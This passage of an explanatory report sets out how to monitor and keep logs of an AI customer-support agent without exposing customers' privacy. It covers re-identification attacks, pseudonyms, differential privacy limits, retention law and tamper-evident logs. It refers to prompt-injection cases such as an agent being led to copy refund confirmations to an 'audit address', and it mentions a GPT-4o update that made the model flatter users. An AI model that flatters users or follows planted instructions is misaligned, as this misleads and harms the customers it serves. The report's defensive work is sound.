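The zeros in the table need more caution because the researchers wrote the pseudonym software for the same identifier formats that the attacker searched for. They show only that the software covered those formats. It might miss a nickname, a misspelt surname or "the customer whose father is in hospital". The customers and faults were invented, and the first diagnostic program used much the same vocabulary as the comparison facts, which made its task easier. The attackers also had no language model to help them combine clues.

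In a smaller test, a language model ran the workflow and explained its steps in writing. After named fields were removed, the combined explanations, tool calls and responses still exposed the customer in 127 of 144 runs. The shop should assume that the agent's reasoning contains names even when no structured field identifies the customer.

### Identifying a customer by counting

Xu and colleagues also gave the attacker a list of how many rows of data each customer had. The attacker looked for a trace with a matching count and identified the customer in 97 of the 240 runs. The attack worked equally well under all 15 policies, including metadata only, because all of them kept the count.

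This poses little risk to Ruth, because the lookup returned one order, as most customers' lookups do. But a hotel that has bought 212 lamps may be the only customer for whom the agent ever retrieves 212 orders. Anyone who knows that number can find the hotel's session, even if a code replaces the hotel's name.

When Xu and colleagues removed seven fields containing row, byte and key counts from the comparison-fact export, the attack found no match in any run, and the first diagnostic program still produced all 210 correct outputs. They didn't test the second program without the counts. The shop needs some volume information to notice bulk access, so it could replace exact counts with ranges, such as "1", "2 to 10" and "more than 10".

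Amounts and times can identify people too. The shop's log keeps the refund of €64 and the time of each call, so a colleague who knows that Ruth got €64 back on Tuesday afternoon can probably find her session. Rounding the time to the hour and replacing the amount with a range would help, but would make it harder to spot an attacker who always asks for one euro less than the refund limit.

Before sharing traces, the shop can run a similar test on its own exports. The shop gives a colleague or a program, acting as the attacker, a few hundred sessions, the customer list and some facts an outsider might know. It then counts how many sessions the attacker can match to a person. The test should cover encoded addresses and free text, and the shop should repeat it whenever a tool starts returning a new field.

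### How long a pseudonym should last

Ruth could keep the code C-41 for one session, a day, a month or forever. A code that lasts one session is enough to show that the order belonged to someone else. It also limits the damage if a reader recognises her, because the colleague who finds the €64 refund learns only about that session, whereas a permanent code would let them read everything Ruth has ever asked the shop.

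Short-lived codes hide patterns that develop slowly. Suppose a fraudster reports a broken lamp every week, and the agent refunds each one. Every session looks normal, and because the fraudster gets a new code each time, four refunds appear to go to four customers. A code that lasts a month would reveal that they all went to the same customer.

Petersen (2018) built a prototype for log data in which the operator sets how long a pseudonym lasts and how often the system may use it before replacing it. The operator can therefore choose how much of each person's behaviour an analyst can link. The shop might give customers a new code each month and staff a new code each day. Tom needs the shorter period because he appears in many more sessions and has few colleagues. If the shop's twelve clerks had permanent codes and one disappeared during Tom's two-week holiday, everybody in the office would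 know it was his.

The gateway can also detect some slow patterns without giving analysts a lasting code. It keeps a private count of each customer's refunds and writes "third refund in 30 days: yes" in the log. This log entry is another comparison fact, so the method only works for patterns that someone has thought of in advance.

Changing pseudonyms with every run doesn't fully prevent linking. Xu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell that two traces came from the same customer and the same input data. When pseudonyms stayed the same across runs, the AUROC was 1.000 in all three workflows. When they changed with each run, it was still 0.963 in the workflow that combines transactions, compared with 0.659 for comparison facts. In the other two workflows, changing pseudonyms and comparison facts had the same AUROC, 0.875 in one and 0.500 in the other.

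The new pseudonyms had nothing in common between runs, so the attacker must have used something else. The exports contained hashes of files and other content, and identical content has an identical hash. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the attacker relied on these hashes, but an operator should treat any plain hash in a log as a possible link between sessions and replace it with a keyed hash whose key changes as often as the pseudonyms do.

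### Who holds the key

A keyed hash can't be decrypted, but someone with the key and the customer list can compute everyone's code and look for a match. The shop needs this ability so that it can find Ruth's session if she complains about one that no detector flagged. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Even if codes change with every session, the key holder can, in a few seconds, compute the code Ruth would have had in each of the month's 300,000 sessions.

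Neither the person who reads the log nor anyone whose work appears in it should hold the key. A clerk whose work is logged could use the key to check whether a complaint concerned him. A simple arrangement is to keep the key in a separate service that creates the codes for the gateway and identifies customers on request only under fixed rules.

This still requires trust in whoever controls the service. Biskup and Flegel, in *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection*, objected to relying on mechanisms outside the system or under the control of potential adversaries. They proposed making an identity recoverable only after suspicious activity reaches a threshold.

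Their method builds on a technique for sharing secrets that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret that unlocks Tom's identity is the number 7, and the threshold is two suspicious events. The system chooses a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, for example

$$f(x)=7+3x.$$

The first suspicious event adds the point (1, 10) to the log. Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so it doesn't reveal where the right one crosses the axis. The second event adds the point (2, 13), and anyone can now draw the line through both points and read off the 7. For a threshold of three, the system uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single point reveals nothing about the secret.

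With this method, even a curious administrator can't identify Tom after one odd refund. But the shop has to decide beforehand which events count and how much each one counts. A session that sends a customer's address to a stranger should reach the threshold on its own, so it would have to release several points at once. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, and customers with unusual but harmless requests may reach it.

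Petersen's prototype lets people decide whether to reveal an identity, but splits the decryption key among several of them. Each applies their part to the encrypted identity, and enough partial results together reveal it. The complete key never exists in one place, so nobody can steal it from a single employee. For a shop with three managers, this may be more practical than scoring events, because the managers can consider circumstances the designers didn't foresee.

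### Pseudonymised data in European law

The shop's pseudonymised log is still personal data for the shop, because the shop can identify Ruth with its key. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but it does apply to pseudonymised data for anyone who can link them back to a person. Sidhu and colleagues nevertheless list pseudonymisation among "rigorous anonymisation techniques".

The rules are less clear for a company that receives the log without the key. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms. Several people complained that nobody had told them about this, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees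 the EU's own institutions, agreed. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice overturned the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on the ruling, it decided three points that matter for logs:

- A person's opinion relates to that person by its nature, so nobody has to examine its content or effects to establish this. Ruth's complaint about the lamp is therefore information about her.
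- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. If a recipient really can't identify the people concerned, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
- An organisation's duty to inform people depends on what it could identify itself when it collected the data. The SRB had to tell people about the transfer whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data the same way as the GDPR. If the shop sends its pseudonymised log to an outside anomaly-detection company, that company might be able to argue that it holds no personal data. The shop can't make the same argument, and its privacy notice has to mention such recipients even if they never learn anyone's name.

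The argument depends on what other data the recipient has. If the company that provides the agent's model also receives the log, it can compare the log's times with the full text it processed and find Ruth's name in its own records. Mondaq's *When Is Personal Not Personal?* summarises an event at which the EDPB, the group of EU regulators, asked companies, public bodies and others about this problem. Participants pointed out that a business often can't see what later recipients can do. A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but a small shop has little power to check whether a large supplier complies.

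The regulators' guidance is still changing. The EDPB adopted guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, before the judgment, and was revising them after it. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) reports that, under the January version, data remain personal if somebody could use additional information to attribute them to an individual.

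In July 2026 it published a draft on anonymous data, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), with comments open until 30 October. Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) explains the draft's three criteria:

1. **No record isolation.** The data contain no combination of values that is unique to one person. The shop's log probably fails here, because only one session may have a €64 refund at 14:10 on a given Tuesday.
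2. **No linkage.** Nobody can reasonably connect a person's record to another record about the same person in a different dataset. The payment company's list of refunds would make this easy.
3. **No inference.** Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. "Third refund in 30 days" is meant to support such a conclusion.

Data that meet all three may count as anonymous. Otherwise the organisation has to investigate further. It can use a contextual approach, which considers what each recipient can actually do, or a simplified one, which doesn't. The simplified approach gives more confidence that the data are anonymous, but the EDPB acknowledges that it can be stricter than the law requires.

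Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines allow some risk of identification, provided the likelihood is "insignificant in reality". It adds that the EDPB expects AI, including agents, to make re-identification quicker and cheaper, so a log that meets this standard today may not do so in a few years. The European Commission has also proposed writing the recipient's point of view into the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the member states' compromise text reportedly dropped the change. Until this is settled, the shop should treat its pseudonymised log as personal data, whoever receives it.

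### Looking for patterns across groups

Some faults are easier to find in a group of sessions than in any one of them, and an analyst looking at a group may not need individual records at all. In 2024 Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use its Claude models. Clio works in four main steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
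2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. A language model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

An analyst then sees descriptions such as "customers ask for a refund on damaged lamps" and the number of conversations in each group. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio recovered the original distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

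Clio also found a network of automated accounts that used similarly worded prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a monitor that read them one by one would have flagged none of them. The shop could use a system like this to find that 200 customers' sessions in a week contain the same odd request to copy a refund confirmation to an "audit address". The system would not find the one session in which the agent sent Martin's address to a stranger, because the minimum group size exists to keep one-off sessions out of the results.

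Clio's privacy protection depends on one language model leaving private details out of its summaries and another detecting any that remain. Anthropic tested this and found few leaks, but a later summary could still include private details, such as a customer's father being in hospital.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee instead. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Imagine two sets of sessions, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except for one session. A randomised procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $S$,

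$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, replacing Ruth's session with any other changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.1, so the result reveals almost nothing about her. At $\varepsilon=1$ the factor is 2.7.

The usual way to do this for a count is to add random noise. Suppose that on a normal day 40 refunds go somewhere other than the original card, and a faulty update raises the number to 300. One session can change the count by at most one, so at $\varepsilon=1$ the noise needs a standard deviation of only about 1.4. Engineers will notice the jump, but they can't tell from the count whether Ruth's refund was part of it.

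Tom needs more protection because he appears in many sessions. If 40 sessions a day run under his account, a guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$ for each session weakens to $\varepsilon=40$ for his whole day, which is effectively no protection. Protecting his whole day at $\varepsilon=1$ requires 40 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 57. The jump from 40 to 300 would still be visible, but a jump to 100 could easily be due to the noise.

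In *Urania* (2025), Daogao Liu, Edith Cohen and colleagues applied differential privacy to a system like Clio. Urania groups conversations with a differentially private method and adds noise when it decides which keywords are common enough in a group to release. A language model then describes the group from those keywords alone. It can't repeat a detail from Ruth's conversation, because it doesn't read the conversation at that stage. However, Urania detects only patterns large enough to stand out from the noise. The phrase "audit address" might be released if it occurred in 200 sessions, but probably not if it occurred in eight.

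The shop can likewise protect the people whose sessions train its detector by adding noise to the table of tool-call probabilities, but the noise makes rare steps harder to measure. If the shop counts at most ten steps per session, replacing one session can change the counts by 20 in total, and at $\varepsilon=1$ the noise has a standard deviation of about 28. That hardly affects a step that occurred 6,000 times, but it obscures the export, which followed only 10 of 20,000 lookups. With several months of data, the export would have occurred often enough to measure.

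### Why differential privacy can't flag one session

An alert about a single session is different from a count, because it is supposed to reveal something about that session. The conflict follows directly from the definition. Let $D$ contain a bad session at position 500 and let $D'$ contain a good one there, with all other sessions the same. Let $S$ be all the results in which the detector flags session 500. The definition then says that the probability of flagging the bad session is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability of flagging the good one. This holds for every pair of a bad and a good session, so it also holds for the averages, which are the recall $R$ and the false-positive rate $F$:

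$$R\le e^{\varepsilon}F.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall can't exceed 2.7%. A recall of 80% requires $e^{\varepsilon}$ to be at least 80, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least about 4.4. The shop's review budget allows a false-positive rate of only about 0.4%, and at that rate even a recall of 70% requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 5.2.

The same limit applies to precision. An alert multiplies the odds that a session is bad by $R/F$, which can't be larger than $e^{\varepsilon}$. The shop's odds are 1 to 999 before an alert, so the best possible results are:

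| ε | Highest recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest precision in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 4.4 | 81% | 7.5% |

These are upper limits for any detector. If an operator accepts $\varepsilon=4.4$, an alert may multiply the odds that Ruth's session was bad by 81. The shop wants alerts to be that informative, but differential privacy exists to prevent this kind of conclusion about one person.

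The limit applies only to the session that the detector is judging. The shop can still protect everyone whose sessions went into the baseline, and the limit doesn't apply to alerts about large groups.

### Protecting only the normal sessions

Some researchers have responded by giving up the privacy guarantee for the people a detector is meant to find. *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Hafiz Asif, Periklis Papakonstantinou and Jaideep Vaidya, 2019) proves that a differentially private method can't identify anomalies accurately. It proposes "sensitive privacy" instead, which protects every record that is normal, or that would become normal if a small number of other records changed.

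Under one of their definitions, a record is an anomaly if only a few others lie within a certain distance of it. Ruth's refund resembles thousands of others, so she keeps her protection. A session in which the agent exports the customer list and e-mails it abroad has no close neighbours, and changing a few other sessions wouldn't make it normal. The detector may therefore flag it accurately.

This works well if rare behaviour is nearly always bad, but in the shop it often isn't. A customer who wants her refund confirmation in Braille, or who is the first to ask for a bank refund, also has no close neighbours, so she would lose her protection.

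*Private Algorithms for the Protected in Social Network Search* (2016), by Michael Kearns, Aaron Roth and colleagues, divides people into a targeted group, such as members of a terrorist network or carriers of a disease, and a protected group of everyone else. Its algorithms search a social network for targets by following the connections of those already found. They add noise when choosing whom to examine next, so that the list of confirmed targets reveals little about any protected person, including one with unusual habits.

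This is fairer to the customer who wants Braille, but it requires a reliable way to tell who belongs to which group. Kearns and colleagues assume a costly check, such as a background investigation or a medical test. In the shop, an employee does the check by reading the session. The guarantee would limit what other people could learn from the list of confirmed faults, but the employee would still have read the 43 good sessions that the detector flagged that day.

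## Setting how long records are kept

Deleting a record protects everyone in it, even if their pseudonyms were weak. The GDPR's storage limitation principle favors shorter retention periods. Longer periods are sometimes needed because some faults come to light only weeks after the session, and some laws set a minimum period for keeping logs.

How long a record stays useful depends on the fault. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and operators retain activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, because public incident reports usually omit sensitive details needed to explain a failure. In one of its examples, a support agent gives generic advice because the tool it uses to look up customers' order histories has hit its usage limit. An investigator could find this cause from an error code months later. For a prompt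 injection or a misunderstood request, the investigator would also need the text the agent received.

Faults in a model's training or design can take especially long to understand. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, and according to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. To investigate a fault like this, the shop would need to know which model version and instructions each session used. Those details contain no customer data, so the shop can keep them for years. If it set one period for the whole trace, it would either keep Martin's address far too long or lose the version numbers too early.

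### The AI Act's six-month minimum

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement. They also include safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as toys and medical devices. An agent that refunds lamps normally falls into neither group, but it could become high-risk if the shop also used it to sort job applications, check customers' creditworthiness or evaluate Tom's work.

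Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12*, a page in its online guide to the Act, lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping its maker monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. An operator of any other system would find it hard to argue that Article 12 requires logging the full text of every tool response.

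Providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the AI system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 19 sets this rule for providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name. Article 26(6), which the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces, sets it for deployers, which use the system. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

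The six-month minimum does not apply if EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". It is unclear when the GDPR would allow a shorter period, because it states a general principle and not a number of months. The minimum would have almost no effect if an operator could use that principle to delete every log after a week, but the exception would have none if six months always applied. An operator can mostly avoid the problem by keeping the required events for six months and deleting the text much earlier.

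None of these logging duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, without changing the wording of the three articles. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* compares the dates:

| High-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
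| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before its start date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. Older systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Operators of agents may not keep this exemption for long, since they often add tools or replace the model, and some of these changes may count as significant.

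The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products if other product law protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products. This power does not extend to Article 26, so a hospital could still have to keep the logs it holds from a medical device even if the manufacturer's duties became lighter.

### What regulators recommend

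For agents that are not high-risk, a useful guide is CNIL's *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), in which France's data protection authority recommends keeping application logs for six months to a year. These logs record what authorised users do in a system, such as viewing or changing a customer's details. The recommendation isn't binding and predates today's agents, but it fits the calls that the shop's agent makes under Tom's account.

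The CNIL considers this period long enough, in most cases, to find security breaches without building up a collection that attracts attackers or invites misuse. Each entry should record who acted, when, the type of action and a reference to the data, but not the data itself. The CNIL accepts up to three years in common cases where an organisation uses logs for internal checks, provided that misuse of the data would seriously endanger people and the organisation has documented procedures for investigating it. An organisation can't justify a longer period merely because prosecutors have years to bring a case.

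The log can also outlast the data it describes. Suppose the shop deletes courier notes 30 days after delivery. If a trace contains a copy of Martin's note, the log would still show his hospital stay for another five months. When the main data are kept for less than six months, the CNIL recommends using pseudonyms in the log or automatically removing the copied data when the originals expire.

Université Toulouse Capitole (2023) keeps computer logs for at most a year, but after three months it uses them only in response to an official demand or in anonymised form. A shop could do the same with its traces, so that engineers lose routine access long before the records are deleted.

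Spain's AEPD is stricter about components that serve several tasks, such as a shared language model, and advises a "no log" or zero data retention policy for them, according to NAVEX's *A closer look at Spain's agentic AI and data protection guidance*. The shop can follow this advice and still keep its own six-month log, because the advice concerns the shared component's copy of the data. If using an agent changes how long an organisation keeps personal data, the organisation must also tell the people concerned, according to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*.

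### What the model provider keeps

The shop's deletion date has no effect on the copy that its model provider holds. In 2025 the large providers published these periods for business customers, except for OpenAI's Operator, which was a consumer product:

| Provider | Ordinary traffic | Separate periods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API: up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | Operator, its browsing agent: up to 90 days for chats and screenshots after the user deletes them |
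| Anthropic | API: up to 30 days | Text flagged as breaking its rules: up to 2 years; the related safety scores: up to 7 years |
| Google | Gemini API: 55 days for detecting abuse | Requests that use Google Search through its cloud platform, Vertex AI: 30 days |

Providers often revise these terms, so the shop should check the version in force when it signs and keep a copy. It should also ask what happens to flagged text. If Ruth writes in anger that she will burn the shop down, a safety filter might flag the message, and a provider that keeps flagged text for two years could still have it long after the shop has deleted its own copy.

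Zero data retention is an arrangement in which the provider processes a request but does not store its text afterwards. Most contracts provide less than the name suggests. In 2025 OpenAI required customers to apply for it and excluded some features that have to store data, while Anthropic still kept the results of its safety checks. Google's cloud customers had to turn off a 24-hour cache and obtain an exemption from abuse logging. The arrangement doesn't cover other companies' tools, so an e-mail service can still keep every message the agent sends through it.

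Without the provider's copy, the shop's own log may hold the only evidence of what the model received. This drawback is usually worth accepting, since the shop can choose which fields to keep and who can read them. But it has to test its own logging before it gives up the provider's copy.

### When a court stops deletion

A provider may also have to keep text it promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI over copyright and argued that deleted conversations might contain evidence. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary API traffic and conversations that users had deleted.

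OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the data it had already saved. It therefore kept text for months that customers expected it to delete within 30 days. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their text.

The shop could face a similar order if a customer sued it. It should be able to suspend deletion of one customer's sessions, known as a legal hold, without suspending it for the whole log. Its privacy notice should also mention that a court or a legal claim can extend the usual retention periods.

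### Measuring how late faults come to light

A case involving OpenAI and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows the risk of deleting records too early. The access at issue occurred on 18 June 2026, but OpenAI learned of it only in August, at least 44 days later. It is not known which records revealed the access, so a longer log might not have made a difference. But a 30-day log would have lost its entries for 18 June two weeks before August began.

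An operator can base its retention period on how long it took to discover past faults. For each known fault, the delay $D$ is the time from the session to the discovery. The record only has to be kept until the discovery, because the operator can then save it for the investigation. If the retention period is $T$, the share of discoveries that come in time is $\Pr(D\le T)$.

Suppose the shop collects 100 faults that its detector missed and somebody later reported. With 20,000 record uses a day, it could compare periods for the text of all sessions as follows (the delays are invented):

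| Period | Reports that arrive in time | Record uses in store |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 58 | 60,000 |
| 7 days | 76 | 140,000 |
| 14 days | 88 | 280,000 |
| 30 days | 95 | 600,000 |
| 90 days | 99 | 1,800,000 |

Extending the period from three days to seven saves the text for 18 more reports and adds 80,000 record uses to the store. Extending it from 30 days to 90 saves the text for only four more reports and adds 1.2 million record uses. No formula determines where to stop, but the shop would struggle to defend keeping everybody's text for 90 days. It could keep most sessions for seven days and those in which the agent sent personal data to a new address for 30. If there are 200 such sessions a day, keeping them for 30 days means storing 12,000 record uses, compared with 600,000 if every session were kept that long.

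The shop should measure reporting delays using sessions that are at least six months old. If it looks only at sessions from the past month, every delay will be under a month, because slower reports haven't arrived yet. It should also record the date of every complaint and of the session concerned, even when it has deleted the text and can no longer investigate. Otherwise, it will miss the delays that are longer than its deletion period.

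Small samples also make delays look shorter than they are. The 95th percentile is the delay that 95% of discoveries do not exceed. The chance that $n$ independent delays all fall below it is $0.95^n$, which is 36% for 20 faults and about 5% for 59. With 59 faults, the shop can be about 95% confident that its longest observed delay is at least as long as 95% of future delays. This holds only if future faults resemble past ones and the faults are unrelated, so ten wrong refunds from one faulty update count as little more than one observation.

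This calculation leaves out faults that nobody notices. The shop may still find some of them by searching old records if it learns about a new attack. The CNIL accepts longer retention for this purpose if the operator documents its reasons. A pseudonymised trace is often enough for the search, since it shows which sessions took an account number from a delivery note.

### Deleting from a log that nobody can alter

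A log is useful as evidence only if nobody can quietly change it. The CNIL recommends signing entries as soon as the system creates them and preventing applications from overwriting old ones. A tamper-evident log goes further by making any later change or deletion visible. It usually does this by including the hash of each entry in the next one:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, $\|$ joins the two and $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256. If somebody changes a refund in entry 2 from €640 to €64, $h_2$ and all later hashes change. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them, so the operator should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, who can detect the change by comparing the saved hash with the one in the log.

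Scheduled deletion is fairly easy, because the shop can remove everything before a certain date and keep the last removed hash as the new starting point. Deletion is harder when Ruth asks the shop to erase her data, or when the text should expire before the rest of the entry. Removing one record from the middle makes the log look tampered with.

The simplest remedy is to keep personal fields out of the chain. The shop stores Ruth's text in an ordinary database with a long random number, and puts only a hash of the two in the chain. While the text exists, an auditor can check it against the hash. After the shop deletes the text and the random number, auditors can still verify the chain, but nobody can recover the text by hashing guesses.

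Another remedy is to encrypt each session's text with its own key and delete the key when the text should be erased. This also makes copies in old backups unreadable, unless the backups contain the key. But an operator that secretly kept a key could still read the text, and future attackers might break the encryption. In its 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains, which have the same problem with erasure, the EDPB treated encrypted personal data as still personal. The shop should use key deletion mainly for backups and also erase the encrypted text where it can.

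Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, rejects encryption as a sufficient answer, because the company under audit often holds the key. The paper describes a commercial system, currently in a few private pilots, that checks whether an agent may take an action and records the decision. Each field in a tool call belongs to one of three tiers:

- Fields that a rule may need and that don't identify anyone, such as the number of attachments, leave the customer's software unchanged.
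- Fields that a rule may need but that identify someone leave only in a reduced form. For a rule against e-mailing outsiders, the system passes on "example.com" instead of Ruth's full address.
- Fields that no rule needs, such as the body of an e-mail, never leave.

The system assigns unclassified fields to the last tier, so forgetting to classify a field can disable a rule but doesn't expose data.

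The customer's software hashes the complete call before reducing its fields, and only the hash and the reduced fields go into the permanent log. The operator can later decide to disclose less without invalidating old entries, because their hashes don't depend on the tiers. An auditor who gets the original call from the customer can confirm that it matches the log.

The design's published formula hashes each call without a random number, so somebody with the customer database could recover a short call, such as a refund, by guessing. The shop should add a random number to each call before hashing it, and delete that number along with the original call.

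The customer's software also computes the hash, so it could report a false one. Oswal argues that a company has little reason to forge evidence about its own agent. That is true if the company wants to prove good behaviour, but a shop that wanted to hide a leak from a regulator would have a reason.

Mistakes in the reduction rules are a more ordinary danger. One of the system's early rules kept the identifier it was meant to remove. The developers now search the whole reduced output for known identifiers, not just the fields where they expect them. The shop can run the same test on its own log.

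### A schedule for the support agent

The shop could combine these methods in a schedule like this. The periods are illustrative and depend on its measured delays:

| Record | Period | Reason | What triggers deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of unflagged sessions | 7 days | Covers about three quarters of late reports | Timer from the end of the session |
| Text of sessions that sent personal data to a new address | 30 days | A wrong disclosure can be dangerous and hard to notice | Timer from the end of the session |
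| Embeddings | 30 days | The detector trains on them after most complaints have arrived | End of training, or day 30 if earlier |
| Pseudonymised trace | 6 months, with routine access for 3 | Card disputes can arrive after about four months | Timer for each day's records |
| Aggregate counts | 25 months | Allows comparison of two Christmas seasons | Timer for each month's counts |
| Flagged session, false alarm | 14 days at most | The shop needs the text only to judge the alert | Reviewer closes the alert, or day 14 |
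| Flagged session, confirmed fault | 6 months after repair | The fault may return or a customer may claim damages | Timer from the repair, unless a claim is open |
| Fault report without names | 3 years | Helps recognise repeated faults | Timer from the repair |
| Backup of the trace | 30 days | Allows recovery after a technical failure | Automatic overwriting |

The shop should merge small groups before it stores the aggregate counts. It should also delete the key for each month's pseudonyms once the last trace from that month expires. For a high-risk system, 180 days would be too short, because six calendar months last 181 to 184 days.

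Backups can keep records past their deletion date. A trace that the shop deletes after six months can survive in a backup for another 30 days, so the shop's privacy notice should give the retention period as seven months. Backing up the session text would extend its retention from seven days to 37. The shop shouldn't back up unflagged text, because losing a week of it in a crash is tolerable. After restoring traces from a backup, the shop has to repeat all deletions made since that backup before anyone can search the records.

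If a customer reports a fault on day six, the shop saves that session as a flagged case and the seven-day timer no longer applies to it. By day 20, the session's text has usually been deleted. The shop can still use the pseudonymised trace, its order records and the sent-mail folder, which may be enough to correct a refund but not to find a planted instruction.

### Checking that records disappear

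A written schedule doesn't delete anything, and engineers often forget copies in test systems or exported files. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, describe software that compares an agent's handling of data with a privacy policy. For each type of data, it represents the policy as five elements:

$$(d^{\text{col}},\,c^{\text{col}},\,c^{\text{pro}},\,c^{\text{dis}},\,c^{\text{ret}})$$

The five elements are the data, the conditions for collecting them, the purposes for using them, the parties that may receive them and the retention period. Several language models read the policy separately, and the software combines their answers by majority vote. It then monitors the agent, describes what happens to each item of data using the same five elements, and warns the user if the policy doesn't permit what the agent does with the data. The retention period for the shop's pseudonymised trace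 would be six months, so a seven-month-old entry would break the policy.

AudAgent runs on the user's device and monitors the data an agent sends and receives there. No program on the device can check whether a provider has erased its copy after 30 days. AudAgent can also miss sensitive data in an unusual form, because its detection tool is based on Presidio, which missed many identifiers in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

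The shop has direct access to its own data stores, so it can use a simpler check. Every night, a program can look up the oldest record of each type and raise an alert if that record is past its limit. Records under legal hold or in open cases need a label with a reason and a review date, or they will either cause false alarms or become permanent exceptions.

To find forgotten copies, the shop can run a session for an invented customer with an unusual name and search for that name after each deletion deadline. The search should cover backups, exported files and the monitor model's explanations, and include encoded forms of the name. If the name turns up in an engineer's test folder on day eight, real customers' text is probably there too.

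## Limiting what human reviewers see and do

Somebody at the shop can open a record for as long as it exists. Reviewers sometimes have to read a session to find out what went wrong, but the shop can often limit the damage before anyone reads it. For example, a reviewer can hold a €64 refund to an unfamiliar account without knowing who asked for it or why.

### Responses that need no reading

After an alert, the shop can pause the session, withdraw a credential or ask the customer to confirm. Of the 50 alerts a day that the shop's review budget allows, 43 are false, so the harm from a mistaken response matters a great deal.

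Pausing one session causes little disruption. If staff decide within half an hour, 43 customers a day wait slightly longer for money that takes days to reach a card anyway. Pausing the whole agent interrupts more than 400 sessions an hour, so the shop should do it only when many sessions seem to be affected. The AEPD's list of measures includes "circuit breakers", which stop an agent automatically if it loops endlessly or opens data in bulk. A pause helps only if it comes before the harmful step, because the shop can't recall an e-mail that contains Martin's address, even if it may get a wrong payment back.

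If each session has its own credential, the key or token that lets the agent use a tool, one refund can be stopped without affecting the others. If all sessions share a credential, withdrawing it after a false alert stops every refund, or about 170 an hour for an agent that issues 4,000 a day. Separate credentials also avoid the need to lock a staff account. Ruth's refund ran under Tom's account, and locking it would also keep Tom from doing his other work.

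To confirm a payment, the shop could ask Ruth, "Send €64 to the bank account ending in 07 instead of your card?" The gateway should write this question from the typed fields, because a hijacked agent could describe the payment misleadingly. It should send the question to the address on file. If the alert is false, Ruth loses a few seconds. But confirmation doesn't help if somebody has taken over her e-mail account, and Ruth can't consent on Martin's behalf to disclosing his address.

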